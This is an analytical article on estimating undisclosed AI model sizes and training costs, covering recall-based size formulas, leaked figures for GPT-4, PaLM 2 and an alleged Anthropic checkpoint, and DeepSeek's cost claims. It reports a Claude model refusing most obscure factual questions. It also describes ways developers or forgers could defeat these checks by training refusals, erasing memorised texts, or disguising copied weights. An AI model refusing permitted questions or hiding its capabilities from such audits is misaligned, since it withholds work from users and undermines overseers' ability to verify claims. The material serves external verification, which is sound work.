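(0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion.

That is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from about 1.5 to 15 trillion. The same no-penalty scoring had given 7.6 trillion on the original questions, so the clean-up and the four extra models lowered the estimate by more than a third. Li put the 4.7 trillion figure in an appendix but left 9.7 trillion in the main table of results.

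The slope affects the exponent, so a small error in the slope changes the size estimate a lot. The table below shows the effect of changing the slope by 10% in each direction. The second column keeps the intercept fixed. A new fit would also move the intercept, because the line must still pass through the middle of the data, so in the last two columns the line pivots around a point at 100 billion parameters.

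| Slope | GPT-5.5, intercept fixed | GPT-5.5, line tilted at 100 billion | A 200-billion-parameter model, same tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.143 | 12 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 216 billion |
| 0.159 | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 200 billion |
| 0.175 | 2.2 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 188 billion |

Tilting the line hardly changes the estimate for the 200-billion-parameter model, which lies among the models used for the fit, but it changes the estimate for GPT-5.5 more than twofold even in the milder case. Such tilts do occur in practice. Li's line for dense models alone has a slope of 0.151 and almost the same intercept, and it gives 7.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Almost no models constrain the line above 1 trillion parameters except DeepSeek V4 Pro and versions of Kimi K2, which are at about 1 trillion.

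The estimate also depends on a small number of questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 77.3% with reasoning on, which the formula converts to 2.2 trillion parameters. Most of the gap between that figure and GPT-5.5's 4.7 trillion comes from about 64 questions in tiers 5 and 6.

Without the penalty, models lose nothing by guessing. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, gets 18% of tier 7 right, almost as much as GPT-5.5. It is very unlikely to have memorized facts that all six reference models missed, so much of the tier 7 score probably comes from lucky guesses or marking errors. The formula estimates this model's size at five times the true figure.

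### Refusals, reasoning and distillation

A model that declines to answer looks as if it doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions, up from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From the two scores, the formula estimates 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 billion for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has published neither size, but a 22-fold cut between successive models is much less likely than a change in willingness to answer. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

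This means a developer could easily make a model look small by training it to say "I don't know" to obscure questions, and many customers would welcome the change. To make a model look bigger, a developer could add lists of obscure facts to the training data or connect the model to a search engine without saying so.

Switching reasoning off can change the estimate just as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro's falls from 2.2 trillion parameters to 181 billion, though the weights are the same. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with or without reasoning. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" with extra computation spent on each answer. Li's formula gives 5.3 trillion for the Pro version, 13% more than for GPT-5.5. The choice of setting therefore adds little to the uncertainty about GPT-5.5's size.

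Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, could make the estimate too high. The storage limit still applies to the smaller model, but most models probably store less than their limit, so distillation from a good larger model could give one more facts than is typical for its size. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 give no clear answer. The formula puts the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.7 times its true size and the 32-billion-parameter model at only half. These models are also a weak test, because DeepSeek distilled them to pass on reasoning skill, not obscure facts.

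For mixture-of-experts models, the score follows total parameters more closely than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. Sturgeon and Chan point out that the gap is partly due to the sample, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range to show a strong correlation. The prediction errors on the original data differed only slightly, at 1.49-fold for total parameters and 1.69-fold for active ones.

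If the estimate does refer to total parameters, it is of little use for calculating training compute, which depends on active parameters and training tokens. For example, if 5% to 11% of GPT-5.5's parameters were active, a total of 4.7 trillion would mean 235 billion to about 520 billion active parameters.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures memory differently and estimates only a minimum size. The test uses 37 texts that almost every developer's training data must contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model is given a fragment of 4 to 24 words and has to supply the next word. Larger models get more of these right. Nikolić adds four obscure texts for comparison and tries 100 fragments of each length from each text in five different wordings, so a full test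 takes 123,000 prompts.

Nikolić calculates a minimum size from these results in two ways and reports the higher minimum. The first method combines all the accuracy figures into a single index and fits a curve to 19 dense open models. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić uses half the predicted size as the minimum. The second method compares the unknown model with each dense model, text by text. If the unknown model does consistently better than a 405-billion-parameter model, Nikolić concludes that it is larger. This method can't give a minimum above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense models in the test.

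Nikolić's results are much lower than Li's. They give a minimum of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Nikolić did not test GPT-5.5. Li's revised formula gives GPT-5.4 about 1.1 trillion parameters, which is consistent with Nikolić's minimum. The minimum can be far below a model's actual size. Among 16 open mixture-of-experts models, it ranged from 11% to 86% of the size that Nikolić lists.

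Nikolić reports that none of these 16 minimums exceeded the model's true size, but one probably did. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22. The model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion because its experts share some of their parameters. Nikolić's minimum of 151 billion is therefore about 7% too high, so these minimums are not guaranteed to hold.

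The two methods can also disagree about which of two models is larger. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate from Li's revised formula falls from 78 to 28 billion parameters, while Nikolić's minimum rises from 35 to 49 billion. Nikolić attributes the fall in Li's estimate to refusals. This is plausible, because even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse Nikolić's request for the next word of *Hamlet*. A developer could still defeat Nikolić's test by training the model to forget the texts. Memorised books can also be evidence of what a developer trained on.

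### Tests against published sizes

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.5's size, so the estimate can't be tested directly. The closest available test uses two open models whose sizes are missing from Li's table but appear in Nikolić's. Li's revised formula gives 296 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion, and 152 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 670 billion. These estimates are too low by factors of 3.4 and 4.4, and both true sizes fall outside the 90% interval.

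Two cases prove little, but there is a reason to expect the interval to be too narrow. Li left some open models out of the fit because they refused too often or because later training had damaged their recall. That is reasonable for finding the general pattern, but nobody knows whether a closed model is one of the exceptions. The error can be large. The formula gives 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 and 58 billion for Hermes 4, though both are retrained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Nikolić's curve came within a factor of two for both.

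The overestimates are smaller than the underestimates. The worst in Li's table is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but gets an estimate of 1.5 trillion, 5.4 times the actual number. If the estimate for GPT-5.5 were equally inflated, the model would still have almost 900 billion. A verifier could reasonably doubt a claim that GPT-5.5 has only 100 billion parameters in total, since the estimate would then be 47 times too high. The same test could not refute a claim of 20 trillion, because a model can easily hold more facts than it will give in its answers.

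## Leaked model sizes, from GPT-4 to a disputed Claude checkpoint

Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 spans a tenfold range. A leak can supply an exact figure, but the verifier then has to judge whether the source is reliable. In 2023, journalists and analysts reported sizes for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and researchers at Microsoft published a size for GPT-3.5-turbo and then withdrew it. In November 2026, an anonymous user uploaded files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and described them as an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters.

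A leak is more credible if several people report it independently and at least one of them had access to the facts. It also helps if the leaker would lose something by being wrong, and if the figures are consistent with each other and with the developer's public statements, though consistency is the easiest of these signs to fake.

### GPT-4: 1.8 trillion parameters

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not disclose its size, hardware, training compute or data in the technical report, citing competition and safety. That month the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters, in an article based on interviews with eight people familiar with the company's history. In June the programmer George Hotz said on the *Latent Space* podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the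 PyTorch software at Meta, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same, so the figure was probably circulating among engineers.

The fullest account came in July from Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. They described a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and about 55 billion shared parameters. Each token passes through two experts. These figures give about 1.83 trillion parameters in total and 277 billion active per token, which they rounded to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. They said the model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats, using about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation.

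The formula for training compute gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

The hardware figures give 1.9×10^25 to 2.4×10^25, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses, and Patel and Wong's own figure was 2.15×10^25. This agreement shows that such a training run was possible, but not that it happened, because all the inputs come from one account.

The calculation doesn't use the 1.8 trillion figure. If GPT-4 had 32 experts instead of 16 and still used two per token, its total size would nearly double, but the formula would give the same training compute. So the only evidence for the total is the word of the people who reported it. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on the total but disagree on the number of experts. They may have had separate sources or heard two versions of the same story.

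In his keynote at NVIDIA's March 2024 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA's slides used the label "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Huang also described training a model of this size on 25,000 A100s in three to five months. NVIDIA had better access than earlier sources because it makes the chips that OpenAI trained on, and its chief executive has reason not to misdescribe a major customer's product in public. However, the SemiAnalysis figures had been public for eight months, and Huang may have been using them as a convenient example.

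OpenAI has neither confirmed nor corrected the figure, which is still the best available. For a regulator, the compute figure has some margin for error. GPT-4 would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 only if the compute figure were more than twice the true value.

### PaLM 2: figures from internal documents

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023. Its technical report describes the largest version as significantly smaller than the largest model in the first PaLM family but trained with more compute. It gives no figures for size or compute.

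Six days later, Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. In 2022, Google had published figures of 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for the original PaLM. The formula gives 7.3×10^24 FLOP for PaLM 2 and 2.5×10^24 for PaLM, a ratio of about 2.9. The leaked figures therefore match Google's report that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train. With 340 billion parameters, any token count below about 1.24 trillion would have contradicted that report.

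Still, anyone who had read that report could have invented a pair of numbers that passed the check. Better reasons to believe the figures are that a named reporter at a large news organisation had seen documents, and that Google could have embarrassed CNBC by disputing them. Google has not published its own figures, and CNBC's account depends on a single set of documents that outsiders can't inspect.

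### GPT-3.5-turbo: a figure that seemed to come from inside

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023), a paper written mostly by Microsoft researchers, listed GPT-3.5-turbo at 20 billion parameters in a table. OpenAI had never given a size, and many readers took the figure for an accidental disclosure because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models on its cloud. The figure was also plausible because OpenAI charged a tenth as much for GPT-3.5-turbo as for its predecessor.

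The team withdrew the paper within days. In their notice, they called the figure a conjecture taken from a Forbes article they had failed to cite, and said they had no direct knowledge of the model's size. The article was a February 2023 column by an outside contributor, published before OpenAI offered GPT-3.5-turbo through its API on 1 March. The paper is no longer evidence for the figure, even if a reader suspects Microsoft of covering up a real disclosure, because the team say they had no better source than the public did.

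The parameter count can also be checked against the model's hidden dimension, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated at 4,096 for a later version. By the parameter formula used for Llama, a dense model of that width would need about 88 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, compared with 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. That would be an odd design, but the estimate doesn't rule out a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters in total.

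### Numbat: an alleged Anthropic checkpoint

In *numbat*, at the start of November 2026, an anonymous account called burner22 offered what it described as a checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. The accompanying model card, a description of the model, attributes it to Anthropic's next "Mythos-class" training run, meaning a successor to Claude Mythos, the company's most capable line of models. The card lists about 14 trillion parameters in 114 layers, with 1,224 experts, and 7.72 terabytes of data in 772 files. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.

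The name Numbat was real. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of its coding tool, Claude Code. DeepLearning.AI's article *Inside Claude Code* noted that the exposed files mentioned an unreleased model by that name. burner22 presents the name as the first reason to believe the upload, but anyone who followed AI news could have known it by November.

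burner22's next reason is that the design matches what one would expect of such a model. This is weak too, because a forger would also choose an expected design. The card combines two published ways of making attention cheaper, Gated DeltaNet and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Each token uses 48 of the experts plus one shared expert, about 4% of the total. 字母榜's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives similar shares for two open models: about 3.7% for Kimi K3 and 3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

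Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half of what the card claims, but this most visible oddity has an innocent explanation. burner22 says that the weights are in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that uses four bits per number, so two numbers fit into a byte. The files label these bytes as ordinary 8-bit numbers, and a site that counts each byte as one parameter will report half the true count, which would be 13.6 trillion here. NVFP4 also needs a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which adds 0.85 terabytes to the 6.8 terabytes of packed numbers. If the site left the scaling factors out of its count, the total is 7.65 terabytes, close to the declared 7.72.

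So the mismatch doesn't prove fakery, but the displayed count doesn't support the claim either. Hugging Face reads the count from each file's header, which lists the shapes of the tables inside, and doesn't check the parameters themselves. *leviathan-19t* demonstrated this with a "19-trillion-parameter" model that consists entirely of zeros. It built on *vacuum-16t*, an empty model with 16.5 trillion parameters, and Solenopsisbot's *NullNet Mini* later declared 1.2 quadrillion. Hugging Face recognises identical blocks and transfers them only once, so uploading the 9.5 terabytes of *leviathan-19t* required sending only a few hundred kilobytes.

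The tests burner22 describes check only the file format. The numbers decode within the expected rounding limits, the scaling factors never become too small to represent, and the index matches the 772 files. A forger could pass these tests by running random numbers through an ordinary NVFP4 converter. burner22 also included a training log and test results, but these are text files that anyone could write.

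Some details count against the upload. burner22 explains the NVFP4 format by saying that Anthropic's evaluation team runs these copies on about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Trainium2 has no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic, so an NVIDIA format is a strange choice for it. The format would still save memory, and 85 chips with 96 gigabytes each can hold 7.72 terabytes. The card also describes the checkpoint as "mid-pretraining" in one place and "pretraining-completion output" in another, while the step count puts it 93% of the way through.

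On 3 November the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported the upload in *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), whose headline presented the leak of a 14-trillion-parameter Anthropic model as fact. The body of the article acknowledged that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's. It quoted no response from the company, and it suggested that the mix of attention methods was Anthropic's secret recipe, although both methods were public. The portal 网易 (NetEase) carried the same headline eleven minutes later.

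burner22 insists that the files are real and refuses to say where they came from. An account created for one upload has no reputation to lose. With no named witness and no confirmation from Anthropic, the claim remains unproven, and a fabrication seems more likely than a leak. Everything on the card could have come from an outsider with public information, and it lacks the one demonstration that would be hard to fake, which is the model predicting text.

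### Telling trained weights from invented ones

Training leaves patterns in a model's parameters that random numbers don't have. The easiest test uses the table that translates tokens into lists of numbers, which is often in the first file. In a trained model, related words such as "dog" and "dogs" have similar lists. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. For random lists of 16,384 numbers, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, the similarity typically differs from 0 by about 0.008. A similarity of 0.3 between "dog" and "dogs" would be almost impossible by chance.

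Singular value decomposition, which researchers also use to find a model's hidden dimension, is another way to tell trained weights from random numbers. It splits a table of numbers into patterns and measures the strength of each. In a large square table of random numbers, the strongest pattern is about twice as strong as the average (root mean square). Trained tables usually have a few patterns many times stronger than average, and rounding to four bits does not remove them. But a forger who knows about the test can add such patterns or copy whole tables from an open model.

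Running the model is a much more decisive test. Numbat's vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, so a model that guesses blindly needs 17 bits per token. A good language model needs around 2 or 3 bits per token on ordinary English. Nobody can reach that score with random numbers, whatever patterns they add to the tables.

A tester could run this test on one large chip instead of 85. Numbat's layers average about 68 gigabytes, so the tester could load one layer at a time, pass a batch of text through it, save the result and load the next. Reading all 7.72 terabytes takes about 26 minutes at 5 gigabytes per second, and downloading them over a gigabit connection takes about 17 hours. burner22 could have published the result of such a run on a text that others chose.

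Even a good score would show only that somebody had trained the parameters. A forger could take Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and copy its experts about five times to get a working model of roughly 14 trillion. To catch this, testers would have to compare the experts with each other and with those of open models, looking for near-duplicates that the forger might have disguised by adding noise or changing their order.

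To then link the model to Anthropic, a tester could compare the token counts that Anthropic's API reports for a text with those from the uploaded tokenizer, the file that specifies how to split text. Matching counts across thousands of unusual strings would suggest a link, but a mismatch would prove little, since a new model may use a new tokenizer. The strongest evidence would be Anthropic's confirmation, or a later release whose answers closely match the checkpoint's.

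### How Mythos 5 came to have 8 trillion parameters

An earlier leak, which Anthropic did acknowledge, meets the criteria well. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) found draft announcements of Claude Mythos in an unsecured data store and reviewed them with outside cybersecurity experts. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the company described the documents as early drafts.

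Articles soon added parameter counts to the story without any such support. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith and an "AI Research Desk" put Claude Mythos 5 at 10 trillion parameters and listed one source, a YouTube video. BestHub's *Anthropic’s Secret ‘Capybara’ Model Leaked* mixed accurate details of Fortune's discovery with a rumoured count of 100 trillion. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* warned that no official source supported the 10 trillion figure, but it gave no source for its own comparison figure of about 1.7 trillion for GPT-4.

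By the autumn, the usual figure for Mythos was about 8 trillion parameters. According to 字母榜, the Financial Times attributed it to industry estimates. Reuters then used it for comparison in August, when it reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. In September, 字母榜 repeated the figure alongside the official sizes of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and noted that ByteDance's model would be larger than Mythos if it reached 10 trillion. The writers kept the words "estimated" and "about", but they were already using the figure to rank other companies' models.

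Three outlets that give the same figure count as three sources only if they got it independently. Suppose the odds that Mythos 5 has roughly 8 trillion parameters start out even, and that an informed source is four times as likely to give this figure if it is true as if it is false. One report then raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports would raise it to 98%, but if two outlets copied the first, it stays at 80%. The factor of four may be too high, because "industry estimates" could mean ten engineers with inside knowledge or one analyst working backwards from the price.

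## DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million training bill

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone can download, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. DeepSeek published this figure itself, with enough detail for outsiders to test it, whereas the sizes of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were leaked. The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors sold shares in NVIDIA and other AI companies. Some US companies and officials suspected that DeepSeek was misstating its costs, but the published numbers are largely consistent with one another, and much of the dispute is about which costs to count.

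### What DeepSeek claimed

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with the same computing speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million bill by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

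| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), and did not pay the $5.6 million to a cloud company. The assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour stands in for the cost of owning and running the chips, and a different rent would change the total in proportion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's count. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it prices an hour at about $1.16.

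DeepSeek also stated that the bill excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see its effect. The $5.576 million is therefore the price of one successful run, and DeepSeek never presented it as the cost of developing the model from scratch.

### Checking the numbers

Anyone can confirm the parameter count because the weights are public. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates it from the model's published dimensions. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. That makes about 654 billion parameters, and the rest of the model accounts for the other 17 billion.

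The parameter route to training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

At the 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have performed

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9×10^24 FLOP.

Dividing the first by the second gives a utilisation of 33%, well within the usual range. However, DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak and lowers utilisation to 17%. DeepSeek kept attention and some other steps in more precise formats, so neither peak is quite right.

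Published estimates of the run's utilisation differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800 and used that version's 8-bit peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by DeepSeek's engineers, reports 39%.

| Operations counted | Chip-hours | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3×10^24 | all stages | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 33% |
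| 3.3×10^24 | all stages | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 17% |
| 3.3×10^24 | pretraining only | 1,500 trillion (8-bit, slower version) | 23% |
| 3.7×10^24, including attention | pretraining only | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 39% |

Zhao and colleagues also provide a cross-check. While comparing two ways of wiring the cluster, they reported that it processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within 0.2% of the bill's pretraining figure. The match is a little more convincing because they had no obvious reason to defend the bill in that passage, though the same company produced both numbers.

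DeepSeek's claim also looks ordinary next to other developers' figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the chip-hours that developers reported for several open models. With compute estimated from parameter counts, Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, reached about 24% of the chips' 16-bit peak, and Apertus, with 70 billion, reached about 30%. DeepSeek's share was somewhat higher, as expected with 8-bit arithmetic, although mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

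Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison for V3's price than the rumoured budgets of American companies. At $2 an hour, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost $62 million, 11 times as much as V3. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters and trained on only slightly more tokens. So the saving comes almost entirely from using fewer parameters for each token, and anyone can confirm the parameter counts from the weights.

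These checks show that a run of the declared size could have cost what DeepSeek reported. They don't show that the run was that size, because halving both the tokens and the chip-hours would have left the utilisation unchanged. V3 beats Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's declared compute. Epoch AI credits V3's better design and found no evidence of underreporting, though a larger hidden run would also help explain the result.

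Because the design is public, someone with a similar cluster could test the claimed speed, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used. Even if the true compute were three times the declared amount, it would be 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25 that matters to a European regulator.

### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the "$6M" headline wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, including about 10,000 each of the H800 and H100 and orders for many H20s, another version for the Chinese market. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* cites the same analysis for a figure of $1.3 billion, so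 SemiAnalysis may have revised its estimate.

The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures are compatible because they differ mainly in what they count. DeepSeek priced one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of building and operating everything around it. A fleet of 50,000 chips accumulates 2.788 million chip-hours in 56 hours, which leaves most of its time for other work. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded and financed it, and that the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

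There is little good evidence on the size and makeup of DeepSeek's chip fleet. Patel and colleagues present their figures as beliefs and refer readers to SemiAnalysis's own chip model for the details. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited their network to just over 2,000 chips, although its design allowed for 16,384. That figure covers only one cluster, not any chips DeepSeek may have had elsewhere.

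There is also a dispute about H100s, which US rules have barred NVIDIA from exporting to China since October 2022. *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story published by CTV News, reports that US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. NVIDIA replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The compute formulas can't settle this because the two chips have the same peak speed, so the run would need about the same number of hours on either.

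### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that the omission was deliberate, because the true amount of compute would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than the public story suggested. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement put the training cost at $294,000.

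The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down this cost. Training R1-Zero, a preliminary model, took 198 hours on 512 H800s. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The Reuters story mentions only the 80 hours, which would cost about $82,000.

The $294,000 also excludes the cost of training V3, the model that R1 started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that cost at roughly $6 million. Using the more precise V3 figure of $5.576 million, the two add up to $5.87 million. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips, but gave no cost for that work. According to Reuters, this was the first time the company acknowledged owning A100s.

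Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated R1's extra training at about $1 million, over three times DeepSeek's figure. It assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers in each training step, a number from DeepSeek's earlier work. The updated paper describes steps of 512 answers. With that number, Epoch AI's formula gives about 5×10^21 FLOP for R1-Zero, around 1% of what the chips could have done in the reported time. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low.

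Utilisation is plausibly this low because the model has to write long answers one token at a time before it can learn from them. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers per round and used them for 16 training steps, so 8,000 steps make 500 rounds of about 24 minutes each. At 50 tokens a second, the longest permitted answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes to write, so the reported hours are believable. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a similar 258,000 H800 hours, or $0.53 million, for the same kind of training on its M1 model.

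This is a much weaker check than the one for V3's pretraining. If 1% and 10% utilisation are both believable, a developer could misstate the compute for this stage by a factor of several and the arithmetic wouldn't reveal it. Peer review doesn't fix this, because referees don't normally inspect a company's usage logs. In this case they got DeepSeek to clarify technical details such as the kinds of data it had used.

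### What belongs in the bill

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses V3 as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting. It proposes that developers count all the technical costs and compute that go into a model, including experiments and versions they later abandon. Otherwise, a developer near a legal threshold could move work from the final run into a category that doesn't count.

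| Item | In the $5.576 million? | Counted under Casper and colleagues' principles? |
|---|---|---|
| The final run | yes | yes |
| Failed runs and abandoned versions | no | yes |
| Small-scale experiments | no | yes |
| Training a teacher model | no | yes |
| Generating and filtering data | not stated | yes |
| Free open models and data from others | no | no |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | not separated | no |
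| Salaries and chip purchases | no | no |

Their count would be higher than DeepSeek's, but it would not include SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure for servers, because they don't count hardware purchases as development.

Experiments can be expensive. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained models similar in scale to its earlier V2 (21 billion active parameters) and V2-Lite (2.4 billion) on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. If DeepSeek ran both formats in full, estimating compute from active parameters and tokens gives 2.8×10^23 FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that would be about $450,000, more than the declared cost of training R1.

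During later training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from a model in the R1 series. Casper and colleagues' main complaint is that DeepSeek left out the cost of this teacher model, and they concluded that the true cost was "much greater" than $6 million. The $294,000 disclosed later weakens this argument, since it would add only 5% to V3's bill. However, V3's teacher may have been an earlier R1 model with its own costs. The case for a much higher total now depends mostly on the cost of experiments and earlier research.

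Under the rule on open resources, an outside company that downloads V3 and trains it further could count V3 as free. DeepSeek could not do the same for R1. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the previous six months, and DeepSeek released V3 less than a month before R1. Without this exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then declare only the cost of finishing it.

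Under the same rule, answers bought through OpenAI's API would count toward the bill, but text from ordinary web pages would not. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models but deny adding such text intentionally. They also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples but thought its method probably worked without them.

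The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, published narrower guidelines in 2024. Casper and colleagues summarise the guidelines as counting only end-to-end training, leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations, and letting the method vary with the context. V3's bill would look nearly complete by that standard. It even includes some work the guidelines exclude, because DeepSeek saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, and the chip-hours cover both calculations.

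Casper and colleagues are right that narrow rules invite evasion, but a narrow figure is also easier to check. An outsider can compare one run's chip-hours with its parameters and tokens. There is no comparable check for a year of experiments, and it is often unclear which model an experiment belongs to. DeepSeek developed a more efficient attention method for V2 and used it again in V3. Charging the cost of that research to both models would count it twice, while charging it only to V2 would understate V3's cost. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are unavoidable and propose an itemised report that an auditor can examine. This would at least show which costs the developer had assigned to the model.

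### What company accounts add

Audited accounts include spending on failed runs as well as successful ones, so nobody has to choose which experiments to count. An auditor can compare the total with invoices and contracts, and directors can face penalties for false statements in a listing document. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they went public in January 2026.

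Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared these disclosures with the companies' published models. Final training runs made up less than half of research computing at both companies, as Epoch AI had earlier estimated for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, its research computing cost at least $11 million, and possibly many times more, not counting anything it spent on serving customers.

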